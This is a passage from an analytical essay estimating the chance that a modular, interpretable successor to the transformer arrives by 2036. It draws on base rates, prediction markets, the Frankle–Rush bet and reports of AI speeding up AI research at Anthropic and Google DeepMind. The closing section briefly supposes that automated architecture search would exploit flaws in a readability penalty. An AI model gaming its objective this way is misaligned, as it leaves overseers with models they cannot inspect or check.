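Alexander's timeline lists two advances after 1967 that are at least as large as the transformer: deep learning and the transformer itself. At a rate of two in 59 years, the chance of another by 2036 is 29 per cent. Counting only the 16 years since 2010 raises the chance to 71 per cent, but that estimate is generous because the period starts with an advance.

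A forecasting question gives a small test of the Lindy formula. In July 2020, Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020) asked about language modelling in December 2025. The transformer was three years old, so the formula would have given it little more than one chance in three of lasting until then. By November 2025, forecasters put the chance that it would still be state of the art that December at 94 per cent. One survival at such odds doesn't refute the formula, but it suggests that a young, well-funded method can be more likely to last than its age implies.

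### From a big advance to a readable successor

Companies may add a new advance to their existing models instead of replacing them. Alexander's timeline includes the training that turned language models into chatbots in 2022 and written-out reasoning in 2024, and developers applied both to transformers. Developers have also incorporated many rival kinds of layer into transformers. Even an advance that replaces its predecessor may be no easier to interpret, as was the case when transformers replaced recurrent networks.

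The chance of a modular and readable successor is therefore a product of three numbers:

chance = A × D × R

A is the chance of a big enough advance, D is the chance that it replaces today's designs instead of being added to them, and R is the chance that the successor is modular and readable.

| Assumption | Cautious | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: an advance as large as the transformer within ten years | 29% | 53% | 71% |
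| D: it displaces today's designs | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| R: the successor is modular and readable | 3% | 10% | 25% |
| Product | 0.2% | 2% | 11% |

The values for A come from the calculations above, but those for D and R are judgements. Of Alexander's four landmarks since 2010, deep learning and the transformer displaced earlier methods, and the later two did not. That suggests a value of about a half for D, and the record of attention's rivals is a reason to go somewhat lower. Neither displacement made leading models easier to read. With none out of two, Laplace's rule, a standard correction for small samples, gives a one in four chance that the next one will, which is the generous value for R. The lower values reflect what the designs tried so far have sacrificed for readability.

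Each extra condition in this method lowers the product, so anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. The steps may also be linked, since it might be easier to make a readable design competitive in a field that makes discoveries quickly. If the three columns were equally likely, the average would be about 4 per cent, twice the middle estimate.

More seriously, the estimates leave out the possibility that companies could make today's networks modular bit by bit, without a big advance. They could start with removable modules for dangerous knowledge, which seem to have few drawbacks at small scale. Giving this route even a 3 per cent chance would more than double the middle estimate. On the other hand, an advance in 2035 would have little time to reach most leading models by the end of 2036. If a new design needs two years to spread, the 53 per cent for A falls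 to 47 per cent.

### The Frankle–Rush wager

In the best-known bet on the subject, which concerns only the architecture, Jonathan Frankle bet Sasha Rush that a transformer-like model would still lead most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027.

Rush made the bet because of S4, a state-space model and forerunner of Mamba that was doing well on several tasks. He had also just prepared a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, and had concluded that nothing important in their core structure was different. When Potts (2022) asked him about the bet that October, in *Podcast episode*, Rush already expected to lose. He said companies have to plan very large training runs years ahead, so they take few risks with the design. He could also see chip makers building hardware around the transformer, which would make alternatives even harder to explore. He had bet against the transformer out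 of optimism that someone in a lab with a small budget could invent something radically new.

The Lindy formula gives Rush about a 45 per cent chance at the time of that interview. It doesn't account for his reasons for pessimism, which have held up well.

The bet's terms don't settle how to count hybrids. Potts asked Rush whether any model with the usual kind of attention would lose him the bet, and Rush answered that he and Frankle would have to figure it out. He was equally unsure about a diffusion model built from transformer blocks. A commenter on Manifold reports asking Rush about mixtures of experts and being told that they count as transformers as long as the experts are transformers. Another commenter raised hybrids such as Jamba, but neither Rush nor Frankle seems to have ruled on them.

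This ambiguity probably explains part of the gap between the Metaculus and Manifold odds. On Metaculus, the chance of a transformer still leading rose from 72 per cent in October 2024 to 90 per cent in early 2025 and 98 per cent in November 2025. On Manifold, where people bet play money, it was 56 per cent in August 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, the latest odds available for the wager itself.

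If hybrids count as transformer-like, Frankle has almost certainly won, because every autumn 2026 design in Raschka's gallery contains attention. Even if they don't count, he is probably ahead, since most of those designs aren't hybrids. But the companies with the best models keep their designs secret, so the two men may have to settle the bet without knowing what those models contain.

Prediction markets give very different probabilities depending on how strictly they define a change. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* required a successor at least as different from transformers as transformers are from recurrent networks, and in December 2025 it gave the transformer a 97 per cent chance of keeping its place. Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* put the chance of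 such a loss at 15 per cent in April 2026. The Lindy formula gives about 16 per cent for an equally large advance over the same period, but the agreement is weak evidence because this market had almost no traders.

Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* was at 44 per cent in February 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Under the market's rules, a model is a transformer if attention, including linear attention, does most of the mixing of information between tokens. Kimi K3 would qualify because its running-summary layers are a form of linear attention. IBM's Granite hybrids, which consist mostly of Mamba-2 layers, probably would not, though they are about as hard to interpret as Kimi K3.

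### What researchers expected

Researchers tend to be less confident in current methods than participants in these markets. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for a report completed in spring 2025. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. More than 60 per cent wanted symbolic methods, such as explicit rules and logic, to make up a large share of future systems.

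The 76 per cent figure is limited evidence about whether something will replace today's networks, because respondents were asked whether scaling up all current approaches, not just language models, would be enough for AGI. Someone could expect AGI to need better memory and still expect developers to add that memory to a transformer. About two-thirds of the respondents worked in universities, where few people can train the largest models. They also answered before general-purpose models solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

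Respondents also chose which parts of the survey to answer. AAAI (2025) states that 31 per cent answered the questions on robots and other AI with a body, and warns that such a group is self-selected. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the 76 per cent figure would be based on about 150 people's answers. The same report lists modular design, with clear requirements for each component, among its open questions about responsibility for AI systems, so the idea has some standing in the field as a research problem, though not as an expected outcome.

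An older forecast shows how doubts of this kind can age. In August 2019, Adam Gleave, then a doctoral student working on AI safety at Berkeley, gave three estimates of how human-level AI might come about. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019) records them:

- a 10 to 20 per cent chance that small variants of existing techniques would be enough, given more computing power
- a 40 to 50 per cent chance that a typical researcher of 2019 could read a doctoral thesis describing the system without too much work, a range that includes the first case but also allows for completely different algorithms
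- about a 50 per cent chance of something radically different

Gleave pointed to problems deep learning had not solved, including memory, applying skills to new tasks, moving from simulated to real robots, and learning from few examples. He thought progress had slowed since 2012 and 2013. He would also be surprised if the current approach to AI were right, because the field had already gone through several fashions, from symbolic programs and expert systems to Bayesian statistics.

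Nobody can score Gleave's forecast until people agree that human-level AI has arrived. But the approach he gave the lowest odds has since done much better than those odds suggest. Transformers, next-token prediction, reinforcement learning and mixtures of experts all existed in 2019, and a researcher from that year could follow a description of Kimi K3. Gleave allowed that existing algorithms might do a lot better with 10,000 times more computing power. At the 4.1-fold annual growth that Gundlach and colleagues cite, a computing budget grows about 19,000-fold in seven years.

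His argument from past fashions relies on a base rate, as Alexander's does. It led him to bet against the method that remained dominant in the field for another seven years.

### AI that does AI research

Forecasting from base rates means assuming that research will continue at roughly its past pace. AI systems now do part of that research, and the companies involved disagree about how much this speeds it up.

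Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes an 11-week examination of Anthropic's internal data by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. METR concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It ruled out extra computing power as the cause and attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. On that estimate, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

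Anthropic removed much of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure from the public report, so outsiders mostly have to trust METR's judgement. Zvi adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that there was one jump and an otherwise steady pace. The scores of unreleased models make the acceleration much clearer.

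Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant overall speed-up in a safety report that month on its Gemini 4 Argon model, according to the Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). It based this finding mainly on a survey of 12 senior staff. AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the company's working code, but people still had to edit about 88 per cent of changes. People also remained crucial for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong. An internal index of 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant.

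That difference means a pace about 1.3 times as fast, the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. The two findings therefore conflict less than they first appear to, though they use different measures. Google's statements are harder to reconcile. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that in late November Google's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent progress. AI can be useful throughout a lab without making the whole lab measurably faster, but Google also has an interest in sounding cautious in a safety report and impressive in an interview.

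Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tasks a machine can mark as right or wrong, which is another reason for caution. On real work inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's benchmark had implied. But Naam's critique uses little or no data from Anthropic, so it doesn't directly contradict METR's finding there.

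If research goes k times as fast as before, ten years count as 10k years in the Lindy estimate, and the chance of an equally large advance becomes 10k/(a + 10k).

| Pace of research | Advance as large as the transformer by 2036 | Advance as large as deep learning by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 53% | 38% |
| 1.3 times as fast | 59% | 45% |
| Twice as fast | 69% | 56% |
| Three times as fast | 77% | 65% |

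These figures are based on the assumption that the search for new architectures speeds up as much as everything else, but nobody has shown this. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the advantages of some designs appear only at large scale, the search also requires expensive training runs, and automated researchers can't substitute for the chips those runs need. Google DeepMind also still leaves some jobs mostly to people, including choosing what to try.

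No company has publicly credited an AI system with inventing the architecture of a leading model. The nearest example in Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests select the best. It sped up one of the calculations used to train Gemini, which the company said in 2025 saved about 1 per cent of training time, but it did not change the network's design. Dubach expects larger advances and cites OpenAI's Sam Altman, who thinks researchers will find another architecture as far ahead of transformers as transformers were of LSTMs.

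### Cleaner or more opaque

Automated research could help readable designs because much of what holds them back is the labour involved. Tracing one simple circuit in OpenAI's sparse networks took a researcher about a day. At that rate, 10,000 circuits would take one person about 45 years, but 1,000 AI agents working at the same speed could finish in ten days. Agents could also write software that makes unusual designs run efficiently on existing chips, which would weaken the hardware lottery. And they could run the careful comparisons that Guide Labs couldn't afford.

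Companies may also want such designs more. Rodriguez points out that each faster round of improvement leaves less time to check a new model before it starts helping to build the next. A model whose parts have known functions might be quicker to check. Anthropic has promised stricter security and monitoring once AI lets it make two years of progress in one, although this doesn't require a readable network.

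The same agents could just as easily make models harder to understand. People designed the transformer, so its design is simple enough for people to explain, even if its weights are not. An automated search could choose an irregular arrangement of layers because it has a slightly lower loss, and as people edit less of the code, fewer of them will notice or mind. Faster progress also means that a delay leaves a design further behind. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a readable design that arrives six months late is 7 points behind. If that rate doubled, it would be 14 points behind.

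The second outcome seems more likely unless companies deliberately aim for the first, because loss is easy to measure and there is no agreed way to measure readability. A company could tell its agents to minimise loss plus a penalty for unreadable parts, but a search through thousands of designs would probably exploit any flaw in the penalty. Anthropic's SoLU experiment suggests how this could happen, since it made more neurons readable but may have made some of the computation harder to find.
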